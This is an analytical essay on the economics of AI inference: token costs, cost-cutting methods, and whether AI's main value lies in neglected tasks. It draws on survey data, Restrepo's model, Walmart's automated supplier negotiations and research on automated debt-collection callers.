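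Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. It also expects providers to keep some of the savings from cheaper computing. Failed runs also cost money, so if an agent succeeds two times in three and the business can tell when it has failed, a finished job costs on average 1.5 times as much as a single run.

A model with a higher price per token can still cost less per job. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as finishing tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Astra's tokens cost five times as much as those of GPT-6 Sol, so it saves the customer money only if it finishes the job with less than a fifth of Sol's tokens.

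A rising bill may also mean that models are doing bigger jobs. Suppose a firm used to spend 1 cent on a reply that would take a clerk two minutes, and now spends $2 on an agent that reconciles a set of accounts, which would take the clerk half a day. The cost per task has risen 200-fold, but only from 1% to 1.7% of the clerk's cost. Spending $2 on the two-minute reply would be a real increase, to twice the clerk's cost. It is therefore more useful to measure the cost of inference as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task.

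The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people who forecast AI progress from the length of the tasks agents can finish overlook what that work costs. By his figures, the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, partly a reply to Ord, argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so fast that the burden may not last. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen, but his token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they could not show whether models were using fewer tokens per task over time.

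The result of a neglected task is worth less than a clerk's time, so automating the task may be too expensive even at a small fraction of the clerk's cost.

In 2026 many firms learned how much they were spending on AI from their invoices. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reported that Uber had capped each employee's AI use at $1,500 a month, and that another company had reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. That company had set no limit on use, according to 赵's *企业AI账单失控*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn that draws on Bloomberg. Most employees at other companies had been on flat-rate subscriptions or capped trials, so their managers had never seen what the tokens cost.

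By November, more than half of businesses were reporting significantly higher AI costs than they had expected (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs*). These costs are hard to predict partly because the same question can produce a different answer, and so a different charge, each time. Colliander (2026) writes in *Ingen vet vad AI kommer kosta* that this makes budgets almost impossible to set.

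The best-documented of these cases involve employees using coding tools and agents with no set end point. They provide little evidence about tasks with a short input and a one-line answer. Uber's monthly cap for one employee would pay for 6.7 million classifications on a small model.

### Ways to lower the cost, and their risks

The simplest way to save money is to use a smaller model. Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple tasks such as classification and its larger models for complex reasoning. In the freight example, Fable 5.2 could read 3,750 tokens and write 500 for $0.05. Haiku 5.5 would do the same for $0.000625, and the yearly bill for 60,000 invoices would fall from $3,000 to $37.50. But if Haiku caught 75% of the overcharges instead of 80%, the switch would lose money overall, because the company would recover $3,600 less while saving $2,962.50 on inference and $540 of the clerk's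 time on flagged invoices.

Firms can also send every case to the small model and pass only the hard ones to the large one. If a small call costs s, a large call costs l, and a share h of cases is passed on, the average cost per case is s + h·l. For the letters above, with a tenth passed to Fable 5.2, the average is about $0.002 per letter, a ninth of the cost of sending every letter to Fable.

This only works if the small model passes the cases it would get wrong to the large model. Suppose that of 100,000 letters the large model alone would mislabel 1,000, while the combination mislabels 3,000 because the small model was often confident when it was wrong. The firm has saved about $1,600 and made 2,000 more mistakes, a saving of about 80 cents for each extra mistake. That is a good trade if a wrong label delays a letter by a day, but a terrible one if it sends an automatic thank-you note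 to a customer with a safety complaint.

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for cases sent in batches, which firms can use if they can wait for the answers. This suits freight invoices but not customers on the phone. A mistake in the instructions affects the whole batch before anyone sees an output.

Caching saves the most when many cases share a long document. Reading a 20,000-token rate agreement costs $0.16 on Fable 5.2, but only $0.004 from the cache. But the developer stores the text for five minutes or an hour, and charges more than the normal price to cache it. Caching therefore helps a firm that checks hundreds of bills against the same agreement in one go, but not the company with eight landlords' statements a year.

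### Costs that are not on the price list

Before a firm relies on a model, it needs to test it on cases with known answers, which is expensive when the errors are rare. The $3,000 sample of 1,000 freight invoices would contain only about 30 overcharges. If the model catches 24 of them, its true catch rate could be from about 63% to 90%. Narrowing that range to a few percentage points would take many thousands of invoices, and the $3,000 is already more than 200 times the cost of sorting 60,000 letters with a small model.

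After paying to connect the model to its software, the firm still needs someone to check the results. If a clerk rechecks 20 invoices a week, that adds $3,120 a year, slightly more than the firm spends on inference at $0.05 per invoice. Banerjee and colleagues account for unreliable output with a risk penalty, but they do not calculate how much a firm should spend on monitoring to reduce that risk.

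Repairs are harder to plan for, because the developer often decides when they happen. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, which trains an existing model further on a customer's own examples. Firms that used it to make a small model good at one task can keep running that model only until OpenAI retires the base model it was built on. The amount of text in a token, the unit of price, can also change between models. According to Anthropic, the definition of the same text-editing tool takes up 974 tokens on its newer models and 745 on older ones, so a newer model with the same price per token could cost about 30% more for the same text.

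Testing costs also delay the savings from falling prices. A company that spends $3,000 a year on inference would save $1,200 a year by moving to a model that is 40% cheaper, but a few days of a programmer's time to rerun the tests and adjust the instructions would use up the first year's savings.

### Where the price of inference still matters

The next table shows the inference cost of different jobs, and how much each result must be worth for that cost to be at most a tenth of its value. The long document has 125,000 tokens, and the model writes a 1,000-token summary.

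| Job | Price of inference | Clerk's time for the same money | Value at which inference takes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a letter, small model | $0.000225 | 0.03 seconds | $0.002 |
| Sort a letter, large model | $0.018 | 2 seconds | $0.18 |
| Sort a letter, large model with 2,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.098 | 12 seconds | $0.98 |
| Summarise a long document, small model | $0.065 | 8 seconds | $0.65 |
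| Summarise a long document, large model | $1.04 | 2 minutes | $10.40 |
| 20-step agent, large model with caching | $0.46 | 55 seconds | $4.60 |
| 20-step agent, large model without caching | $2.94 | 6 minutes | $29 |

Inference is now rarely too expensive for tasks that would take a clerk a few minutes and that a model can complete in one call. Whether such a task is worth automating depends on the fixed cost and the time the clerk spends on review.

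Price still matters when each case is worth almost nothing and there are very many cases. A web shop that used a model to check 100 million page visits a month for signs of confusion would pay $22,500 a month for a small model or $1.8 million for a large one, if each visit cost as much as one classification.

Caching also matters when a small result takes many steps. If a customer pays an invoice $4 short, an agent that finds the invoice, writes to the customer and follows up could easily need 20 steps. At $2.94 a run without caching, and with two runs in three ending in payment, recovering the $4 would cost an average of $4.41. With caching, it would cost about 70 cents.

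## The argument that most of the value lies in work nobody was doing

An agent that recovers a $4 underpayment for 70 cents makes money on a task no firm would give to a clerk. But a firm can profit from thousands of tasks like this and still gain more from doing its ordinary work cheaply. Anyone who thinks that AI's main value lies in neglected tasks has to defend five premises:

1. Many neglected tasks have positive value.
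2. Inference on them now costs less than that value.
3. The output is good enough at that cost.
4. The gains from these tasks together exceed the savings on existing work.
5. Nothing else stops firms from doing them.

The same model has to be both cheap enough and accurate enough, since a small one may make too many mistakes and a large one may cost too much. Current price lists support the claim about cost for tasks that take a single call, and some firms have found neglected tasks that are profitable to automate. Quality and the remaining obstacles vary a good deal from firm to firm.

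Only the fourth premise compares new work with old, so the claim that new work holds most of the value depends on it. A manager deciding whether to check freight bills can ignore this premise, because the check is worth doing if it brings in more than it costs. The premise matters to people measuring AI's effect on a whole economy. If new work is worth more than the savings, estimates that count only savings, such as Li and colleagues', miss over half of the gain.

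### Who has argued it

The people associated with this argument have mostly defended parts of it. In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders hold that AI will take over a task when it beats people on speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if it does the job less well. By scale they mean that a model can do in millions of places at once what a person does well in one. A marketer can predict which people will respond to an advert, but only software can do so for every product, website and user, thousands of times a second. No firm could have paid people to choose an advert for each page view, so this counts as new work under the fourth premise. Schneier and Sanders do not claim that most of AI's value comes from such work. They also think many customer service chatbots are a mistake, because firms buy them for their scale and customers then have to get past them to reach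 help.

The programmer Simon Willison (2023) described the same effect in his own work, in a post titled *AI-enhanced development makes me more ambitious with my projects*. A year later Willison (2024) explained it with another programmer's argument that someone who codes ten times as fast can try ten ideas in the time one used to take. He estimated that he was five to ten times faster on the portions of code that a model writes for him. On this account, the gain comes from projects he would never have started at the old speed. In 2023 he also quoted the investors Paul Kedrosky and Eric Norlin, who wrote that software had been so expensive for so long that the world had produced too little of it for decades.

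Aaron Levie made the broadest claim, in an essay published on 26 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Why AI might create more marketing jobs, not fewer*. In the passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Levie predicts that the vast majority of future AI tokens will go to things workers don't do today, such as reviewing contracts that nobody would have reviewed. Levie has a commercial interest in this, since he is co-founder and chief executive of Box, which sells a platform for storing and managing companies' documents and would probably get more business if more contracts were reviewed. He was also among the first technology executives to declare their companies "AI-first", according to Every's *Box CEO Aaron Levie on Why AI Agents Won’t Take Your Job*.

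Backman, an academic economist, makes a more modest version of the argument in *The boring case for AI*. He uses Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to prepare a conference budget and to convert his CV to the format a grant agency wants. Both uses save labor on tasks he had to do anyway. But he also built a small website to accompany a paper on housing returns, where readers can change the mix of assets and see how the results change. He writes that economists could have built such pages for years, but almost none did, because it wasn't worth it.

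Levie and Backman both appeal to the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 he described how more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption, because people found so many more uses for them. Backman's example is the word processor, which made revision easier, so papers went through more drafts.

### New and existing work on a demand curve

Whether new work outweighs savings is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose a firm ranks every task it could do by value. If each task costs c, the firm does all the tasks worth more than c and leaves the rest. Let Q(c) be the number it does. Economists call the percentage by which Q rises when c falls by 1% the elasticity of demand, ε. The simplest assumption is that ε is the same at every cost:

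Q(c) = Q₀ × (c/c₀)^(−ε)

Here c₀ is the old cost and Q₀ the number of tasks the firm did at that cost.

Now the cost falls to c₁, and k = c₀/c₁ is how many times cheaper a task has become. The savings on existing work are (c₀ − c₁) × Q₀, because the firm pays less for each task it was already doing. Each new task brings in its value minus c₁. That is almost the full fall in cost for a task that was nearly worth doing before, and almost nothing for one that has only just become worthwhile. The gains from old and new tasks together equal the area under the demand curve between the two costs:

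total gain = ∫ Q(c) dc from c₁ to c₀ = c₀Q₀ × (1 − k^(ε−1)) / (1 − ε)

If ε is 1, this becomes c₀Q₀ × ln k. Savings on existing work account for c₀Q₀ × (1 − 1/k) of that, and the rest is the value of new work.

Suppose a firm has clerks do 1,000 checks at $3.00 each, a model cuts the cost to $0.30, and the elasticity is 1. The firm now does 10,000 checks. It saves $2,700 on the old ones and gains about $4,208 from the 9,000 new ones, so 61% of the total gain comes from new work. The firm gains an average of only 47 cents per new check, compared with $2.70 per old one, but there are nine times as many new checks.

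The thousand most valuable new checks, worth between $1.50 and $3.00 each, account for about $1,780 of the gain, while the 5,000 least valuable, worth less than 60 cents each, account for about $580. The firm would therefore get most of the benefit by finding the tasks that were almost worth its clerks' time.

The next table shows how the result depends on the elasticity and on the fall in cost.

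| Elasticity | Tasks done after a tenfold fall, for each one before | Share of those tasks that are new | New work's share of the gain, twofold fall | Tenfold fall | Hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 68% | 15% | 34% | 45% |
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 28% | 61% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 31.6 | 97% | 40% | 79% | 95% |

After a tenfold fall in cost, new work supplies more than half of the gain if the elasticity exceeds about 0.78. The threshold is 2 after a twofold fall and 0.56 after a hundredfold fall. If the elasticity is 0.5 or less, new work never supplies half, however far the cost falls, because its share of the gain approaches the elasticity, ε, as the cost approaches zero.

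Levie's prediction is about tokens, so it could come true even if the fourth premise is false. At an elasticity of 0.5, 68% of the tasks done after a tenfold fall in cost are new. These new tasks provide only 34% of the gain, but they use 68% of the tokens if every task uses the same number.

The Jevons paradox is also a different claim from the fourth premise. It says that total spending rises when a task gets cheaper, which requires an elasticity above 1. At an elasticity of 0.9, a firm whose costs fell tenfold would spend about a fifth less, but new work would still supply 56% of the gain.

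So whether neglected tasks are the main source of value depends on the elasticity and the fall in cost, and few people have measured either for office work. The elasticity is hard to observe because tasks that nobody does leave no records. The price of inference is a poor measure of the fall in cost because it leaves out review and fixed cost. A clerk checks a freight bill for $3.00 and a model reads one for $0.05. At an elasticity of 1, that sixtyfold fall would give new work 76% of the gain. With review and fixed cost included, the automated check costs $0.56, so the fall is 5.4 times and the share of new work drops to 52%.

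The elasticity is unlikely to stay constant over so wide a range. A company with 60,000 freight bills can check at most 60,000, and after that a lower price brings in no new checks. The calculation also assumes that the model takes over all the existing work. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the cost falls tenfold, but the firm keeps people on half of its existing tasks because mistakes there would be expensive. The savings on existing work halve, and the share of value that comes from new work rises from 34% to 51%. The fourth premise can therefore become true simply because firms do not trust a model with their important work.

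### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated on average that 27% of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done (Anthropic, 2025). They also reported using Claude in 59% of their work, so the new tasks made up roughly 16% of everything they did.

In question 17 of Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, employees reported what percentage of their current work with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise" ("no one would have done it if Claude hadn't"). The lowest of the five answer bands was 0–20%, so nobody could answer zero. Researchers usually average such answers by using the middle of each band, as Anthropic did in a later survey. If Anthropic did so here, an engineer with no new work counted as 10%, and the same answers would be consistent with a true average from 17% to 37%.

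The employees mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation, testing and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. They also fixed "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly structured code that people usually put off. Anthropic classified 8.6% of the tasks in its internal Claude Code records as papercut fixes, which are close to neglected tasks in the strict sense. People had ranked work like this lowest, so 27% of the work was probably less than 27% of the value.

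More than half of the employees said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude, so a lot of the new work still took up an engineer's time. One said Claude was probably not worth using for a task of under ten minutes. Another blamed the "cold start problem". Engineers know things about their team's code that Claude does not, and explaining them can take longer than doing the job. A firm that wants 60,000 freight bills checked can write one explanation for all of them, but a small task that comes up only once needs its own, so many such tasks will probably stay undone.

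The survey also offers weak evidence about elasticity. Across almost all kinds of work, employees reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more. If an engineer spent 10% less time on debugging and fixed 50% more bugs, for example, each fix would take 60% of the time it used to, and the implied elasticity would be about 0.8. These figures are invented because the employees answered on a five-point scale, but any combination of less time and more output implies an elasticity below 1. The measure counts only the engineers' time, not the cost of tokens.

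There are several reasons to be cautious about the 27%. The survey began by asking for the employee's name, and everyone who answered works for the company that sells the product. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal chat channels, where enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer, and the other 64 by messaging 207 people directly. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Claude, and people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work. Anthropic cites research by the evaluation group METR in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

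Anthropic's employees also do not pay for tokens. Willison (2026) pointed this out when staff had agents rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and that Claude Code depends on, in another programming language. At list prices the tokens would have cost about $165,000. Claude Code then started 10% faster on Linux, and users otherwise barely noticed the change, which is a good result for a rewrite. The project may well have been worth the money, but engineers with free tokens will also start projects that are not worth what the tokens would cost.

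Surveys of other workplaces find that AI creates new tasks about as often as it replaces existing ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 firms answered, roughly one in ten of those asked. Of the firms that used AI, 44% used it to augment workers, 10% to replace tasks and 11% to create new ones, according to the economist Liya Palagashvili's Senate testimony, *AI and the American Workforce* (2026). The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in Noahpinion, interprets the 11% as firms that started "a task no one had been doing". But some of these tasks may be extra work that AI creates for people, such as checking its output, rather than work the firms had neglected.

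A survey of 2,000 American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, reported by NBC News, found a similar balance. Among full-time workers, 20% said AI had taken over parts of their job and 15% said they had started tasks they would not have done without it. According to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, one worker in five said in July 2026 that AI now did all or nearly all of a task they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. All of these surveys count people or firms, so they cannot show whether the new tasks are worth more than the savings.

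### Tokens and wages

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that conversations with Claude about higher-paid occupations' tasks tended to use more tokens. It matched each work conversation to the occupation that usually does the task and compared the number of tokens with that occupation's median wage. A typical conversation in the top third of occupations by wage used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the bottom third. For example, marketing managers earn $80 an hour and editors $37, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks. If most inference went to tiny tasks that nobody had time for, one might expect the tokens to go mainly to low-value work instead.

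The relationship between pay and token use is loose. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. Anthropic attributes 44% of the overall pattern to the kinds of output that better-paid occupations need, since building an app takes far more tokens than explaining something. People also took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about better-paid work, so they stayed involved rather than just handing the task over.

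This evidence is weaker against the neglected-task argument than it first appears. Tokens measure cost, and a task that uses few of them can still be worth a lot. Well-paid occupations probably have more neglected tasks, because their workers' time is expensive. Ten minutes of a marketing manager's time costs $13.33, compared with $4 for a statistical assistant's, so a ten-minute job worth $10 goes undone if only the manager can do it. In Anthropic's data, reviewing a contract that nobody would otherwise have reviewed counts as a lawyer's task, so it adds to the tokens of a high-wage occupation.

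Anthropic also looked only at conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, its tool for delegating longer office tasks. A firm that sorts letters or checks freight bills by the thousand would normally connect its own software to the model, and the comparison excluded that traffic. The finding shows that people who talk to Claude about well-paid work use more tokens per conversation. It is little evidence about unattended inference on small cases, which the argument is mainly about.

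### Restrepo's case that compute goes elsewhere

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, gives the best theoretical reason to think that AI's value will lie elsewhere. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. The paper is about the long run after someone has developed artificial general intelligence, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute (computing capacity). Compute is limited at any moment, so the economy has to allocate it among possible uses.

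In his model, people and machines can both supply any kind of work:

amount of work done = L + Q/α

L is the human labour that goes into a task, Q is the compute, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. A is the value of the output that one more unit of compute would produce in its best use. Automating a unit of work therefore has an opportunity cost of A × α, regardless of the electricity bill, and the economy automates the work only if the result is worth at least that much.

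Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot grow without limit unless people or machines do more of it, or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed. His examples include hospitality, design, customer support and the work of academic economists.

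Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work. Suppose only people supplied some essential kind of work, in a fixed amount, while machines produced more and more of everything else. Each extra unit of the essential work would become more valuable until it was worth the compute needed to automate it. The value of supplementary work may never rise that far. Suppose replacing an hour of a hotel receptionist's work takes 50 units of compute, and each unit could produce $2 of output in fusion research. The machine then costs $100 an hour, so the hotel is better off paying a person $25. He therefore thinks firms may never automate a large part of present-day work, because growth does not depend on it.

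Fortune covered this under the headline *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which is a stronger claim than Restrepo's. His theorem implies only that some supplementary work may stay with people, and he leaves open how much.

Neglected tasks are almost certainly supplementary in his sense. If economic growth depended on chasing $4 underpayments, somebody would already be chasing them. So if compute goes first to the most valuable uses, small tasks will be among the last to get it.

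But they can still reach the front, because the rule depends on α as well as on A. A task that is unimportant to the economy can still be worth automating if it needs very little compute. The supplementary work that Restrepo expects people to keep, such as live performance and looking after guests, takes a lot of compute to imitate. By the estimates he cites, a human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and the economy's computers together do about 10^21, which would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. No shop could afford a brain's worth of compute to sort a letter, but sorting one takes only about a fortieth of a cent's worth.

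### Which price of compute

In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo in the same conference volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept much of his framework but doubt that the economy will reach his end state soon. They argue that many tasks still cost several orders of magnitude more with AI than with people, so automation may stay unattractive to firms long after it becomes possible. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in processors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Better algorithms contributed as much to language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, but algorithms have theoretical limits too. Thompson and colleagues want future models to explain how the economy produces compute, since the supply of compute determines how fast everything else happens.

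They cite as evidence the study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, which Thompson co-wrote. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for some vision tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate includes the cost of building a system for each task, so the warning applies less to small reading and writing tasks, which a general model can do from written instructions.

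In their reply, Thompson and colleagues also question the division into bottlenecks and supplementary work. They describe an economy in which tasks substitute for one another so well that expanding any one of them is enough for unlimited growth. No task is a bottleneck in that economy, so Restrepo's reason for sending compute to essential work first no longer applies. They add that people shift their spending toward things like entertainment and education as they get richer, so work that looks supplementary today may attract a growing share of spending.

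Restrepo and the people who expect most of the value to come from neglected tasks are largely talking about different prices. A firm that checks its freight bills pays today's list price for tokens. Restrepo's A is what compute could earn in its best alternative use, in an economy where machines can do everything. The two prices would be equal in a perfectly competitive market, and the list price would rise if someone found a far more valuable use for the same chips.

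How far inference prices could rise before a neglected task stopped being worth automating depends on how much inference the task needs. The freight check nets about $0.40 per bill after spending $0.05 on inference, so it would still pay if inference became almost nine times as expensive. Sorting a letter costs $0.000225 in inference. If it saves six seconds of a clerk's time, worth 5 cents, the price could rise more than 200-fold, leaving aside set-up and review. The agent that recovers $4 for 70 cents would stop paying if inference became nearly six times as expensive.

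In Restrepo's analysis, the price of compute can rise or fall. If the supply of compute limits automation, the value of a unit of compute falls steadily as supply grows, and more small tasks become worth doing. If algorithms are the limit, each breakthrough can create a valuable new use for compute and raise its price for a while. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with compute limiting some tasks and algorithms limiting others.

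The two views conflict over the fourth premise. In Restrepo's long run, output grows in proportion to compute and most compute goes into bottleneck work. A firm has a limited number of freight bills and each check is worth about a dollar, so the checks' share of total output shrinks towards zero even if the firm checks every bill at a profit. The neglected-task argument holds only if new small tasks keep appearing as fast as the old ones run out. Richer people want different things, which gives some reason to expect this, but nobody has shown that new tasks would appear fast enough.

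## Work that began once it became cheap enough

An employee who says that AI let her start a new task usually can't say what the task was worth. To measure its worth, a firm needs to take a task that it does now but nobody did before, and compare the results with similar cases in which nobody did the task.

Firms usually don't compare results with and without the automated work. Suppose a company starts checking its 60,000 freight bills with a model, and its freight spending falls 2% the next year. Fuel may have become cheaper, or the company may have shipped less. If it checked a random half of its bills and paid the rest as before, cheaper fuel would affect both halves, and any difference between them would come from the checking.

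A trial with a comparison group can still answer the wrong question, because many trials compare AI with a person doing the same work. For a neglected task, the alternative is no work at all, or whatever cheap substitute the firm was using. The comparisons are related like this:

AI − nothing = (AI − person) + (person − nothing)

Suppose a lender gets back 85% of late payments if a person phones the borrowers, 80% if a machine does and 65% if nobody does. A trial comparing the machine with human callers would show that it is 5 points worse, but a lender that couldn't afford human callers would gain 15 points by using it.

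### Suppliers that Walmart never bargained with

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of its agreements with them are boilerplate, according to *Chatbot Negotiations*, an article from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. The article summarises a 2022 Harvard Business Review account by Remko Van Hoek of the University of Arkansas and several co-authors, who wrote that hiring more buyers to bargain with these suppliers would have cost more than it brought in. MIT Sloan Management Review reported that most of the small suppliers were negotiating with Walmart for the first time, which is good evidence that nobody had done this work before.

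In early 2021 Walmart tested a chatbot in Canada for three months. Fortune (2021) described its maker, the start-up Pactum, as built for the "long tail" of small contracts. The pilot involved 89 suppliers, five buyers, and finance, treasury and legal staff, according to the conference organiser ProcureCon Supply Chain. The suppliers provided things that Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services.

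Walmart wanted better payment schedules from its suppliers, and in return it would soften the clause that let it end a contract at any time. It could also offer a supplier more business in exchange for a lower price. Buyers described likely scenarios, and Pactum's software turned them into scripts for a chatbot. According to *AI powers procurement at Walmart*, an article from the Association for Supply Chain Management, the chatbot can concede only a limited amount on each point.

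A hypothetical $10,000 contract shows how such limits could work. Walmart pays after 30 days and can borrow at 6% a year, so another 30 days to pay is worth about $49 to it. A 2% discount is worth $200. The buyers estimate that promising 60 days' notice before ending the contract costs Walmart $60 on average. The chatbot may trade the notice for the discount, which nets $140, or for the discount and later payment, which nets $189. It is not allowed to trade the notice for later payment alone, because that loses $11. If the supplier counters with a 1% discount, the chatbot can accept because the trade still nets $40. If the supplier rejects every permitted trade, the old terms stay in force.

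Walmart's chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. The company saved an average of 1.5%. It then extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, and by late 2022 the chatbot was closing deals with 68% of suppliers at an average saving of 3%.

On a $10,000 contract, a 64% chance of saving 1.5% is worth $96. That pays for about three hours of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, and a professional buyer costs more. Walmart's managers were probably right that people could not do this work at a profit.

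It is harder to say how much the chatbot earned. Michael DeWitt, Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing, co-wrote the Harvard Business Review account. The pilot had no control group, and prices may have been moving anyway. The suppliers who agreed may also have been the ones with the most room to cut. The 1.5% saving comes from only about 57 deals.

A control group would have had to be far larger than the pilot. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16σ²/δ² cases in each group, where δ is the size of the effect to be detected and σ is the standard deviation of results across cases. Walmart saved an average of 0.96% across all the suppliers, including those who did not agree. If a typical supplier's prices vary by 10% from one year to the next for other reasons, the trial needs about 1,700 suppliers in each group. Walmart had around 20,000 on standard terms, so it could have run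 a trial that size.

Other published figures for the savings range from 1% to 10%. Pactum's chief executive, Martin Rand, told Fortune in April 2021 that a customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each deal. MIT Sloan Management Review later reported average savings of 7% to 10% at Walmart, after Walmart had moved on to medium-sized suppliers. Pactum now gives a typical range of 1% to 7% across its customers. These figures may all be accurate for different contracts and definitions of a saving, but they all come from firms that sell the system or chose to buy it.

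Part of the saving comes at suppliers' expense. Payment 30 days later is worth $49 to Walmart, but it costs a small supplier that borrows at 12% about $99. Suppliers that agree presumably value the longer notice more than that, and about a third never reached a deal, which suggests that they could refuse. A firm can reasonably count its whole saving as the value of the new work, but an estimate of the gains to the whole economy has to subtract what the suppliers gave up and add what they got.

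Suppliers seem to have liked the arrangement. In interviews after the pilot, 83% of those who had closed a deal spoke well of it, partly because they could answer at their own pace. This sample is not neutral, because it leaves out suppliers who did not get a deal. Bloomberg later found that about 75% preferred the chatbot to a human buyer, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. A teaching case, Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Pactum's AI contract negotiations*, mentions difficulties maintaining supplier relationships at Walmart and the shipping company Maersk.

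Walmart's pilot came more than a year before ChatGPT and used a chatbot that followed scripts with predictable outcomes. It shows that cheap automation can create new work, but it isn't evidence about cheap inference from language models. Walmart could spread the cost of writing scripts over thousands of suppliers. Smaller firms can't, so Pactum's pricing may matter as much to them as its technology. Genuine Cable Group pays its software provider a share of the savings, which turns most of the fixed cost into a marginal one and shifts the risk to the provider.

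### Supplier negotiations since 2025

Language models should make automated negotiation systems cheaper to set up, since a buyer can describe the limits in ordinary sentences. Reports since 2025 show wider use but no better measurement of the results. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart now lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, but gives no savings figure. At Maersk, a person still approves the final agreement. Pactum advertises 2,500 negotiations at the industrial company Honeywell, with payment terms improved by 10%, but without a control group.

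Meng Li's *AI and Procurement* describes a field experiment in which a trading company asked suppliers on an online platform for wholesale prices. Suppliers quoted higher prices to a chatbot than to human buyers, but the chatbot's quotes fell when the buyer signalled that a smart system would recommend which supplier to choose. A firm that sends a chatbot to suppliers it had never contacted before may therefore receive higher quotes, although it also gets more of them to choose from.

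In the three experiments in *Brave new procurement deals*, people played suppliers negotiating with a buyer built on ChatGPT. The chatbot won better terms when it was competitive and more trust when it was collaborative. Terms probably matter more with a supplier that a firm deals with once a year. The firm chooses between the two approaches once, then applies that choice to thousands of suppliers.

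*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation extends bargaining to contracts firms cannot negotiate one by one, so systematic errors grow along with the gains. The paper compares agents with the best play that game theory predicts for a buyer and a supplier who each know things the other does not. The comparison shows whether an agent created value, gave it to the other side or destroyed it, for instance by accepting a deal worse than no deal. An agent that accepted 20,000 contracts that were on average $20 worse than no deal would lose $400,000, and each contract would look too small to investigate.

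Small contracts can be profitable but account for little of what a firm gains from automated purchasing. Suppose a firm spends $10 billion a year, with the usual 80% going to major suppliers. If it saves 3% on contracts with 68% of its small suppliers, and those contracts are of average size, it gains about $41 million. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Walmart International gained 5% or more by automating negotiations over $7 billion of spending, much of it through online auctions. A 5% gain on the firm's $8 billion with major suppliers would be $400 million, about ten times as much, from contracts that its buyers were already negotiating.

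### Small debts and automated callers

Economists have studied automated debt collection much more carefully. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 22 million cases from a Chinese online lender, starting in April 2021. The lender employs more than 2,000 human callers and introduced automated ones in 2018 to handle the volume of late payments and save on labour.

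The automated caller's voice is easy to recognise as synthetic. It confirms the borrower's name, states the amount overdue and usually asks for payment within two hours. It then sorts the answer into one of seven categories, such as a promise to pay, a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and replies accordingly. It can agree to payment by the end of the day, but no later.

People always handle a borrower's first late payment. For later ones, the lender permanently assigns nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of outstanding principal to automated callers. Human callers take over larger debts by the sixth day.

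Choi and colleagues used this rule for a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and below an arbitrary cutoff. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so if repayment jumps at 300, the callers are the likely reason. Their sample had over a million cases between 100 and 500 yuan. They checked that the borrowers' other characteristics did not jump at the cutoff.

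The lender also runs a randomised trial. Each month it takes a random 10% of the larger debts and splits them in half. Human callers handle one half throughout. Automated callers handle the other half from day 2 to day 5, and people take over on day 6.

In both comparisons, Choi and colleagues measured repayments as a share of the amount overdue and discounted them at 24% a year so that earlier repayments count for more. The table shows how many percentage points less the lender collected with automated callers.

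| Days past due | Debts around 300 yuan, automated callers throughout | Larger debts, automated callers until day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | | 12 |
| 10 | | 2 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
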